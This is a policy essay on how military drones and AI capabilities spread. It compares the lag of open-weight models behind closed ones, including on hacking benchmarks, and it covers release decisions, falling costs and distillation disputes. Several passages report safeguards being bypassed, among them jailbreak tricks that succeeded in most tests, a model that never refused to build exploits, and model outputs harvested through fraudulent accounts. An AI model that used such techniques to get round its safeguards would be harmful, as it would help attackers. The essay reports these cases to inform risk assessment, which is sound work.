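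DroneXL blames weak enforcement and argues that production on this scale would collapse without imported chips. That is probably true if the supply of every such chip stopped, but governments would have to police an enormous trade to stop it. Russia depends on foreign transistors, but their supply is hard to restrict. Only a few companies may make a particular model, but many distributors resell it, and most of their customers are harmless.

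China has more power over small drones than any Western government because it makes so many of the parts. In September 2023 it began requiring export licences for certain drones and components, and it extended the rules a year later. Its controls can hurt a single company. When China sanctioned the American drone maker Skydio in October 2024, Skydio had to ration batteries to one per drone. But the controls did not stop mass production in the war. Ukraine's total output rose from 800,000 drones in 2023 to at least 4 million in 2025. Chinese manufacturers earn money from both sides, and the Chinese government has not tried to cut off either side completely.

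### Whether drones spread easily

Many analysts expected drones to spread quickly and upset the balance of power. In *The Drone Revolution in Military Affairs*, Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2021) summarise and then test this view, which holds that drones are cheap and easy to build, favour the attacker, and narrow the gap between strong and weak countries. CNAS's *Proliferated Drones* argues that American export limits hold back American companies without stopping the spread, because comparable drones from other countries are already on the market.

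In *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare* (2016), the political scientists Andrea and Mauro Gilli make the best-known case against the common assumption that military hardware spreads easily. An extract published as *Are We Really Entering the Age of Drone Warfare* emphasises that, even after acquiring the aircraft, a country needs a complex and expensive support system and experience in coordinating large numbers of advanced machines. Gilli and Gilli concluded that drones were unlikely to cause more wars or redistribute military power.

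Simple countermeasures, such as rifle fire and off-the-shelf software, could defeat the drones of 2016, according to an article in The Diplomat that year. *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (Calcara, Gilli and colleagues, 2022) treats air warfare as a lasting competition between hiding and finding, and drones as one more part of it.

Ukraine's drone production during the war is the clearest evidence against the sceptics. Its output rose from a few thousand FPV drones to millions in three years, despite bombardment. However, Gilli and Gilli were writing mainly about large military drones, such as the Global Hawk, an American surveillance aircraft that needs a runway and satellite links. An FPV drone needs neither, so it can operate without much of the support system that they thought would limit the spread of drones.

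The prediction about countermeasures was partly right. Jamming the radio link between drone and pilot became the main defence, and it defeated many drones. Manufacturers responded by connecting some drones to their pilots with a long fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming can't affect. Defenders also adopted cheap parts. Powers reports that the Prytula Foundation, a Ukrainian charity, says its interceptor drones cost less than $2,000 each and can bring down a Geran. The cost per successful interception would be higher if it included missed interceptions, radar and crews.

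The argument about organisation has held up best. Vernon estimates that the best units and drones get almost ten times the results of the worst. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, finds that most FPV drones are only as effective as their pilots. American systems backed by millions of dollars did badly in Ukraine at first, and the companies that later succeeded did so by developing and testing their products at the front. Firsov describes Ukrainian commanders watching every movement on screens while reconnaissance drones find targets for the FPV pilots, and another army would not get this system just by buying the same quadcopters.

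But Ukraine built this organisation in about three years, and Russia did much the same. Steckler argues that a total war removes most of the barriers to adopting new military technology, while an army at peace can take 12 years to replace its fitness test. The need for organisation therefore delays some users much more than others, and may be a serious obstacle for an army with no urgent reason to change or a small group that has to hide.

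Neither side gained a lasting advantage from small drones, because the other could buy the same parts. The evidence on how drones affect the balance of power is mixed, since they helped a smaller country resist a larger one but also made the larger one more dangerous.

### What stayed scarce

Drone production has increased repeatedly but still depends on Chinese parts. vctr.media lists Chinese New Year, when factories in China close, among the hidden costs of making FPV drones in Ukraine. The National Security and Defense Council says Ukraine has moved component production into the country. Steckler, who focuses on what the United States would need for a major war, finds that there are not yet alternatives to Chinese components for mass production. Both claims could be true if Ukrainian factories still need Chinese materials and smaller parts to make their components.

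Money and advanced technology are poor substitutes for such a supply chain. The United States makes about 100,000 combat drones a year, according to a Bloomberg figure cited in Euromaidan Press. That is a small fraction of Ukraine's output, yet even Ukraine has too few. The same article cites an estimate that a brigade uses several hundred FPV drones a month but needs around 2,500.

Skilled pilots are also scarce, but software can now do part of their job. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law sells a guidance module for $300 per drone. Software of this kind can keep a drone on course towards a target the pilot has already chosen, even if the radio link fails. Steckler cites a 2025 study in which AI-assisted navigation raised the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%, although the strikes remained imprecise. Such software reduces the skill pilots need, much as MediaTek's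 reference designs reduced the engineering skill needed to make phones. Every drone system still needs at least one pilot, and many need a crew.

### How far the comparison with software goes

Every drone needs a new set of parts, and an FPV drone usually destroys itself on its first successful flight, so armies have to keep buying. Controls on parts should therefore work better against drones than against model weights, which can be copied without new parts. Even so, the controls on drone parts mostly changed the routes by which armies got them and the prices they paid. Chips for advanced AI might be easier to control than transistors because far fewer companies make them and each chip costs thousands of dollars.

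Drones are also easier to trace than AI models. CAR could follow a serial number from a wreck in Iraq to a shop in another country. Someone who receives a fraudulent email written by an AI model usually has no comparable way to learn which model wrote it, let alone who ran it and where they got it.

The lesson about organisation applies only partly to AI. Steckler expects software-only AI tools to be easier to build and scale than autonomous drones, but still to face technical limits, institutional resistance and difficulty fitting into existing work. That describes a large military institution, whereas a criminal working alone has no doctrine to rewrite or procurement office to persuade, and can test a new tool in minutes without losing equipment.

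## What an open-weight release hands over, and how far behind it is

In 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of its model GLM-5.3. Z.ai's release page, *GLM-5.3*, lists 753 billion weights. At one byte per weight, they take up about 750 gigabytes and fit on an ordinary external hard drive. Hugging Face, which hosts the files, counted 410,074 downloads in a month, and other users had already published 37 compressed versions and three fine-tuned ones.

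None of the 16 notable open releases covered in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) came with enough detail about its training data to meet the standard definition of open-source AI. The licence that comes with the weights may forbid certain uses, but developers can rarely enforce it. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence prohibits.

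### What the developer gives up

A company that runs its own model can watch for misuse, close accounts, repair a safeguard when someone finds a way around it, and withdraw the model altogether. A developer that publishes the weights loses these options permanently, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. The developer can still release a corrected version, but anyone who prefers the old one can keep using it.

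Many users want this. A business that has built a product on an open-weight model knows that nobody can change or retire the model without the business's consent, whereas providers of closed models do this to their customers.

The main safeguard left after release is the model's own training to refuse harmful requests, which users can cheaply remove by fine-tuning. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the government's standards agency, tested how well this training works before anyone tampers with it. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded GLM-5.3's predecessor from Hugging Face and ran it on its own servers, without Z.ai's involvement. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI added publicly known tricks for getting around refusals. It never refused the ten tasks that had no obviously malicious purpose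 but involved building exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw in other software. It also answered more of CAISI's sensitive biology questions than the American models did.

### Measuring the lag

The usual way to measure the lag is to take an open-weight model's score and find when a closed model first scored as high. OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, for example, and the Chinese company DeepSeek matched several of its scores with the open-weight R1 on 20 January 2025, 130 days later. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) also gives a lag of 130 days for R1, using an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

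The table lists five estimates for general capability. One comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, and another from an analysis of 17 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), eight private and nine public.

| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight model on each day from January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 under a stricter rule |
| Analysis of 17 benchmarks | Dates on which open and closed models first passed the same scores | 4–6 months on public tests, 8–10 on private ones |
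| CAISI | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) with GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | About 6 months |
| Mozilla | Length of the tasks that models can complete, September 2026 | About 4.4 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model on 3 December 2026 | 93 days |

Much of the disagreement comes from how each group decides that one model has caught up with another. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and found the latest date on which the leading closed model was not clearly better. Because the scores are uncertain, it recalculated them many times from random samples of the test results, and counted a closed model as matched if the open-weight model beat it in at least 5% of the recalculations. This rule is generous to open-weight models. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the average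 lag rose from four months to six.

Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6. That is above GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and below Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). But the margin of error on Kimi's score ran from 148.4 to 159.3, so Kimi and Gemini may have been level.

CAISI uses a method from educational testing that can compare models even if they took different tests, as long as the tests overlap. It gives each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ, and assumes that the model will succeed with probability

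1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has an even chance of success. CAISI estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit the actual results, here from 35 models and 15 benchmarks. It reports ability on a scale where 400 more points multiply the odds of success by ten, which would raise an even chance to about 91%.

The analysis of 17 benchmarks measures lag as the time between a closed model first passing a given score, such as 40%, and an open-weight model doing the same. An open-weight model that jumps from 20% to 50% passes several such scores at once, and closed models may have passed some of them long before. This method therefore tends to give longer lags than comparing the open-weight model with the latest closed model it has matched.

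The lag also depends on when it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November 2026. By 3 December no open-weight model had overtaken it, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Raschka found that the leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

It is hard to say whether the lag is shrinking. Epoch AI's average was three months from January 2023 to October 2025, slightly less than its figure for early 2026. In the analysis of 17 benchmarks, the gap was smallest when R1 came out and has grown since. In June 2026, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) drew a trend line through one popular index and found that the lag would reach zero on that date. Dborin did not take the forecast seriously, because the average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed at just under five months. Raschka's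 93-day lag, measured on the forecast date, came from a related index.

The lag also depends on the skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a gap of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. For proliferation, the lag on dangerous skills matters more, and the best measurements of it are for hacking.

### How far behind on hacking

AISI tested two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, in two ways. It began with 70 narrow tasks, each of which tests a specific skill such as finding a flaw in a program, working out what a program does without its source code, attacking a website or breaking a cipher. AISI graded the tasks by the human experience they require:

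- 18 for people with a technical background but little knowledge of security
- 25 for apprentices with roughly one to three years' experience
- 19 for practitioners with three to ten years
- 8 for experts with more than ten years

Each model had five attempts per task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. V4-Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

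The other test was a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", with about 20 machines in four sections. The attacker starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps in order, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. Overall, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also seven months older and was not a leading model for hacking even when it was new.

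AISI concluded that open-weight models were four to seven months behind on hacking. Its unpublished tests of models from January to September 2025 had found a lag of six to ten months.

The open-weight models were also much cheaper to use, at the developers' advertised prices:

| Open-weight model and closed equivalent | Cost per narrow task | Cost of a 100-million-token network attack |
|---|---|---|
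| GLM-5.2 / Opus 4.6 | $6.12 / $15.17 | $46 / $85 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro / Opus 4.5 | $0.28 / $12.50 | $1.19 / $85 |

The costs per task cover only tasks that both models solved every time. AISI ran the open-weight models through other hosts, so its actual costs may have differed.

The simulated network was easier to attack than a well-defended real one, because it had no defenders, no security software and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI gives less weight to the network results than to the narrow tasks, because it has only a few such networks. When a model stalls, the results don't show whether it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or can't keep a long plan going. AISI did not try to get the best possible performance from the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

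Other tests gave similar results. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's index of cyber tests. The models and tests differ, so the longer lag does not mean that open-weight models had fallen further behind since July.

A lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in skill when closed models improve quickly. In April 2026, AISI saw some of its largest jumps ever, from Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. That July, AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Kimi K3 reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. On 41 tasks involving flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript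 engine, it never ran code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome, while the best models did so on 20 tasks on average.

But Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts, compared with six or seven out of ten for the best closed models. This difference in reliability matters to a defender, but an attacker who can retry cheaply may need only one success.

### What the comparisons miss

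Public tests understate how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, and suggests that their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones. CAISI's software engineering results fit this explanation. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of repairing faults in real programs, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in another language, they scored 42% and 78%. The wider gap on PortBench may partly reflect the task, since rewriting a whole program is a bigger job than repairing one fault. Still, Z.ai had described GLM-5.2's coding as roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, while CAISI found it significantly worse on PortBench than the older Opus 4.6.

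The comparisons also leave out closed models that developers have not released. Suppose a laboratory finishes a model in January and releases it in April, and an open-weight model matches it in August. The measured lag is four months, but the laboratory was seven months ahead. For a hospital that wants to repair its systems before attackers get such a model, the useful figure is how long defenders can use one before attackers can.

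These two biases make the measured lag too short, but other problems can make it too long. Researchers often run open-weight models through hosting companies to keep private test questions away from the developers, and a badly configured host can lower a model's scores. CAISI also tested the closed models with some of their safeguards switched off. A criminal who rents a closed model faces those safeguards, and may get more help from a weaker model that does not refuse.

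### Z.ai's two-week delay

In mid-August 2026, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but said it would hold back the weights for two weeks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that the company wanted time to test the model and strengthen its safety controls. Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 to find security flaws, but its hacking skills developed faster than the company expected. In Z.ai's own tests, it scored 54% on the Chrome exploit tasks, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2 and 78% for the best closed model.

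The model was already available to rent, according to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. So the delay held back only the copies that Z.ai could not monitor. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, responded to the announcement by warning that open-weight models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI sells closed models, so it has a commercial interest in this argument as well as experience of the risk.

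Delaying an open-weight release gives defenders time to use the model before attackers can run it unsupervised. Z.ai gave selected security partners early access and offered to scan open-source projects for flaws. It says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious. But someone has to write a fix for each flaw, and users have to install it, so two weeks is probably too short for most of this work. Anthropic gave defenders much longer with Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced in April 2026 and made available only to trusted organisations. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that these organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities before GLM-5.3 arrived.

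Delaying a release does not preserve the developer's control afterwards. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the model after release. Even the unmodified model had weak safeguards. Fasano and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, used simple techniques to get around them in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, while the same techniques never worked on Anthropic's protected models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but CAISI had already found that GLM-5.2 never refused to build exploits.

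A company that delays a release also can't make others wait. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. They propose that developers release weights in stages, and only with good evidence that a model is safe.

### The case for openness

Many people have good reasons to want the weights. A hospital or law firm can run an open-weight model on its own machines without sending confidential records to another company. Some safety research needs access to the weights, including work by AISI's own staff. Open-weight models also put pressure on prices. On one set of tests, GLM-5.3 scored 60 points at $0.68 per task, while Claude Opus 5 scored 63 at $2.34.

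Openness also helps people whom large AI companies have little reason to serve. Mozilla, which campaigns for open software, describes a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for the Māori language, and farmers in East Africa who use a model offline on their phones to diagnose diseased cassava plants. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) adds that most countries cannot train a leading model themselves. Only 39 countries host public cloud data centres, and only 30 of those offer the chips AI needs. The others can adapt an open-weight model or depend on a foreign service.

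Gomes also argues that restrictions without a supervised alternative push people towards unmonitored tools. In a survey Gomes cites, 69% of 302 cybersecurity leaders knew or suspected their employees were using prohibited AI tools. That suggests workplace bans are hard to enforce, but it is weak evidence of what criminals would do without open-weight models.

The argument that open weights help defenders is more disputed. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in because safeguards had stopped American closed models from helping. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital cannot.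 Lambert (2026), a supporter of openness, reconsidered the risk in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* after a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures in October, but thought the strain on emergency security teams looked like a sign that the system was working.

### The marginal-risk test

Defenders of open release often propose a marginal-risk test, which measures how much a release adds to what people can already get. If a criminal could do the same thing with an older open-weight model, a search engine or a rented closed model, then withholding the new model would prevent very little harm and lose its benefits. Amazon's Ergo easily passes this test for general capability, because Kimi K3.1 Pro was already available and scored higher.

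GLM-5.3 is a harder case. It did not exceed the hacking skill of the closed models of August 2026, but those models had safeguards and monitoring, and earlier open-weight models were much weaker. On the Chrome exploit tasks, Z.ai reported scores of 32% for Kimi K3 and 54% for GLM-5.3. So people who disagree about the release may agree on the model's capabilities but not on whether a rented, supervised model is a fair substitute for one that anyone can run in private.

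A series of releases can also pass the test one at a time while adding up to a large increase in danger. If every developer compares its new model only with the last open-weight release, each can truthfully claim to add little, even though the best freely available model becomes far more dangerous over a few years. A comparison with a fixed baseline, such as what an attacker could do without any AI, would show the total change but would attribute all of it to the latest developer.

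Critics reply that release is also irreversible, whereas a developer that wrongly withholds a model can publish it later. This is a good reason to wait when testing is incomplete and the possible harm is severe. It is a weaker reason when a rival is about to publish an equivalent model, because the capability will spread anyway and waiting only postpones the benefits.

An open-weight model that can break into a poorly defended network can still do so when closed models are far ahead of it, so the length of the lag alone does not determine how dangerous the model is. The danger will decrease only if defenders use the intervening months to secure the network, and many lack access to the best closed models or the staff to act on what those models find.

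## The falling cost of rebuilding and running a capability

The lag between closed and open-weight models shows when a capability becomes freely available. Its cost then affects how many people can use it and how often. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives an early example from image recognition. Training a program to classify the photographs in a standard collection with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

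Training and inference both get cheaper, for much the same reasons.

### Why the same capability gets cheaper

Between 2006 and 2021, the amount of computation that a dollar bought on the graphics processing units (GPUs) that AI developers use doubled about every two years, or grew by a factor of 1.4 a year. Image-recognition algorithms improved faster. Between 2012 and 2022, the computation they needed to reach a given accuracy halved every nine months, or fell by a factor of 2.5 a year. Together, the two gains cut the cost by a factor of about 3.6 a year, close to the 3.8 a year implied by the fall from $1,000 to $5.

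Developers also learn to fit the same ability into smaller models. In Epoch AI's data, the June 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4 had about 1.8 trillion weights. A year later, Google's Gemma 2 had 27 billion and scored slightly higher on LMArena, a site where people compare two answers without knowing which models wrote them. At the same number of bytes per weight, Gemma 2 needs less than a sixtieth of the memory.

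Competition leads companies to pass some of these savings on to customers. Any company with suitable chips can host an open-weight model, so no host can charge much more than its costs for long. The developer of a closed model has more freedom to set its price, but loses customers when a rival offers a similarly capable model for less.

### A formula for the decline

If the cost of a job falls by the same factor every year, then

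C(t) = C0 / g^t

where C0 is the cost now, t is the number of years and g is the yearly factor of decline. At g = 5, a job that costs $1,000,000 today will cost $8,000 after three years, because 5 × 5 × 5 = 125. At g = 10 it will cost $1,000.

Solving for t gives the time until the job fits a budget B:

t = ln(C0 / B) / ln g

Someone with $10,000 to spend on the million-dollar job would have to wait about 2.9 years at g = 5, or two years at g = 10. Someone with only $1,000 would have to wait about 4.3 years at g = 5, or three years at g = 10. As long as g stays constant, a small budget delays access but does not prevent it.

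### How fast prices have fallen

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) measures the cost of completing a whole benchmark. Most earlier work compared prices per token, which can mislead because newer models often use many more tokens. The paper multiplies the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price any provider charged, using prices from April 2024 to October 2025.

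They then removed every model that was both worse and more expensive than an earlier one, since a sensible buyer would ignore it. To the rest they fitted the equation

ln(price) = β0 + β1 · ln(score / (1 − score)) + β2 · t

The middle term controls for performance, so β2 measures how price changes over time among models with the same score. Their price falls by a factor of g = e^(−β2) each year.

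Prices fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and by a factor of 11.7 on a set of competition mathematics problems. On SWE-Bench Verified, the public test of software repair, the estimated factor was 4.7, but it rests on only 13 data points. Its 90% confidence interval runs from 0.7 to 32, so the price may not have fallen.

Gundlach and colleagues also tried to separate the causes of the price decline. They repeated the analysis with only open-weight models, whose prices should stay close to the cost of running them, and found that prices fell by a factor of 4.6 a year for science and 4.7 for mathematics. Dividing by the yearly improvement in chips leaves a factor of a little over 3, which they attribute to better algorithms. Prices for mathematics fell faster when closed models were included, which may mean that the developers of those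 models were cutting profit margins, although the confidence intervals overlap.

The value of g varies widely between levels of performance. On the science questions, the price of reaching the highest band of scores fell by a factor of 31 a year, and the price of reaching the lowest by only 1.7. The first model to reach a new level usually does so inefficiently, which leaves plenty to improve, while most of the easy savings on older capabilities have already been made. A capability that has just left the frontier will therefore probably get cheaper very quickly at first and more slowly later, although the formula assumes a constant rate.

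Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) give a newer, lower estimate in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*. They used weekly data from February 2024 to October 2026 from OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells access to most developers' models. After accounting for capability, speed and other features, they found that the price per token fell by 71% a year, so g is about 3.4 (1/0.29).

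Almost none of this decline came from price cuts. List prices changed in only 3.5% of the weeks a model was on sale, and weighted by use, the prices of existing models rose by about 11% a year. Customers pay less by moving to new models. On OpenRouter this means changing one string of text in a program, and many customers do it quickly. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned more than 80% of revenue there in early 2025, then lost three-quarters of that share within four weeks of its successor's release. OpenRouter attracts customers who want to be able to switch, so large companies probably move more slowly.

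*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) gives a cruder figure that doesn't adjust for quality. The median list price fell from about $30 per million tokens in early 2023 to under $0.50 in early 2026, or by a factor of at least 3.9 a year.

| Estimate | g | Cost of a $1,000,000 job after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, mathematics | 11.7 | $600 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, science | 5.3 | $6,700 |
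| Gundlach and colleagues, software repair | 4.7 | $10,000 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, lowest band in science | 1.7 | $204,000 |
| *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, median list price | 3.9 | $17,000 |
| Zhang and colleagues, price per token | 3.4 | $25,000 |

The last column applies each rate for three years, twice as long as the period Gundlach and colleagues studied. Their main estimates describe a buyer who always picks the best value, as someone with a tight budget and one specific task would. Zhang and colleagues describe what the marketplace's customers actually use, using more recent data. For a capability that was at the frontier a year or two ago, a factor between 3 and 10 seems reasonable. For an older one, 2 is a safer assumption.

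### Who benefits when computing gets cheaper

Pilz and colleagues point out that falling costs help rich developers as well as poor ones. They write a model's performance as

p = f_a(f_h(i))

where i is the money spent on training, f_h converts money into computation, and f_a converts computation into performance. Better chips raise f_h and better algorithms raise f_a. The result is an "access effect", in which a given level of performance takes less money, and a "performance effect", in which a given amount of money buys more performance.

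Suppose a new capability costs $100 million to train and that this cost falls by a factor of g = 5 each year. A company that can spend $4 million will get the capability after two years, and a research group with $160,000 will get it after four. The laboratory that had it first will still be ahead, because by then it can spend another $100 million on training that would originally have cost $62.5 billion.

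This suggests that most dangerous capabilities will appear first in the models of the biggest spenders, who can test for them, warn others and use their stronger models for defence. Pilz and colleagues doubt that such defence will work against every threat. Even a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxin designed with a slightly weaker model.

The leader's advantage also shrinks when a task leaves little room for improvement. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better program is worth very little. Some harmful tasks are probably similar. Once a cheap model can write a fraudulent email that most people believe, a criminal gains little from a better model, and a defender's better model can't make the email less convincing.

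The example above assumes that everyone's budget stays the same and that everyone learns of improvements at the same time. But the leading laboratories have increased their spending much faster than others and now keep many of their methods secret, so their lead is larger than the example suggests. The example also assumes that people can use only the models they train themselves. Open-weight releases, rental, theft and distillation all break this assumption.

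### Distillation as a way to rebuild cheaply

Distillation trains a student model on a teacher model's answers, so the student can learn to solve problems without repeating the teacher's long process of trial and error. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones that cost customers less.

In Epoch AI's data, Qwen2.5 32B, an Alibaba model with about 33 billion weights, scored 47% on GPQA-Diamond. A version that DeepSeek trained on the output of its much larger R1 model scored 62% with the same number of weights.

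In 2026, distillation of closed models became a point of dispute between the United States and China. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributes more than 13 million of these to MiniMax and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US congressional committee the same month that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to collect its models' output.

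The later accusations were larger. In June, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting about 28 million responses, according to Ofonagoro's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (2026). Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, accuses seven Chinese laboratories, including Alibaba again (over 151 million exchanges between May and July), Moonshot (over 23 million in the same period) and DeepSeek (over 12.1 million in 14 days).

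US security agencies made a similar accusation against six Chinese companies that month. The agencies called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy, according to Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026). Ruberry (2026) reports in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* that OpenAI then accused Moonshot of distilling its models on a wide scale.

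China's commerce ministry called the American claims groundless and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted on them. Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, quote a ministry spokesperson who described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use. That is true of distillation in general, but it does not address the charge that the accused companies used fraudulent accounts and broke the terms of service.

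Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, said that Moonshot had drawn on Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3, which was released in July. A Moonshot employee, Randy Xia, replied that Fable had come out only 15 days before K3 and joked that training a frontier model in that time would be a world record, according to 华尔街见闻's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*. Even if Xia's dates are right, they don't rule out distillation from earlier Claude models. But researchers quoted by Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, said there was no evidence for Kratsios's claim.

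Moonshot attributes K3's improvement to its own changes in the model's design. *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (李, 2026) reports that Dean Ball of OpenAI, who criticised K3's release, conceded that distillation could not explain its performance. This is fairly strong evidence, because Ball works for a competitor and had no obvious reason to defend Moonshot.

The number of exchanges does not measure how much ability the student models gained, because an exchange may be a short answer or a long program. Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot secretly passed its own customers' requests to Claude and saved at least some of the answers, so part of the traffic may never have reached a training set. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that neither the agencies nor Anthropic measured how much China's wider AI sector depends on distillation. Large-scale distillation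 probably happened, but nobody has shown how far behind the Chinese models would be without it.

Anthropic argues that a student model does not acquire its teacher's safeguards through distillation. It also found in its own research that distillation can help a student gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the exchanges contain little about those subjects, because general reasoning is useful for both. If so, a developer cannot prevent this just by making its model refuse dangerous questions. Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping distillation, so it would be useful for others to repeat this research.

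Distillation is cheap only compared with developing the same abilities from scratch. The student model's developer still needs engineers, a capable model to start from, and enough chips to train it.

### What fits on a home computer

In August 2025, Epoch AI found that the best models able to run on one gaming graphics card, Nvidia's RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500, matched the frontier models of 6 to 12 months earlier. Alibaba's Qwen3 30B, for example, scored 53 on the Artificial Analysis index in July 2025, while OpenAI's o1 had scored 52 the previous December. Qwen3 30B was still slightly behind on GPQA-Diamond, scoring 71% to o1's 75%. Epoch AI warns that tuning to benchmarks may hide a longer gap.

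The largest open-weight models are now far too big for the memory of such hardware. An RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes of memory. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which at one byte each take up 2,800 gigabytes, or 88 cards. Compressed to half a byte each, they would need 44 cards, which would cost about $110,000 at $2,500 per card, not including the computers to hold them. K3 is divided into 896 "experts" and uses only 16 at a time, which greatly reduces the computation for each token. But the next token may need different experts, so the whole model has to stay in fast memory. Keeping most of it on ordinary disks is possible but very slow.

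Osman (2026), in *The Desktop Frontier*, forecasts that one RTX 5090 will be able to run a model as capable as GLM-5.2 in roughly 18 months. GLM-5.2 was already about six months behind the frontier when it came out, so the forecast implies that home users would be about two years behind. That is a longer gap than Epoch AI's, even though Osman founded a company that works on local AI and may be optimistic.

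Most people don't need to own the hardware, because they can rent it or pay a host per token. A home computer matters most to someone who wants to leave no record with a supplier. That person has to accept a weaker model or spend as much as a small business would.

### What long runs cost

Cheaper tokens do not necessarily make a difficult job cheap. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running a full benchmark stayed level or rose, even as the price of reaching any given score fell. People were testing larger models that reasoned for longer, and some runs of SWE-Bench Verified cost thousands of dollars. Agents add to this cost because they may take hundreds of steps, reread their earlier work and start again after a failure.

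In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits for about $1,000 each. A criminal group can easily afford that, but someone who wants to attack hundreds of different programs may not be able to. If the cost falls by a factor of five each year (g = 5), the same exploit would cost $200 after one year and $40 after two. At g = 1.7, it would still cost about $350 after two years.

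The formula applies only to a job that stays the same, and an attacker's job often changes. Once users install the fix for a flaw, the exploit for it no longer works on their computers, and the attacker has to pay to find another flaw. If defenders have already used better models to remove the flaws that are easy to find, the new search will take longer and may cost more than the last one, even though each token is cheaper.

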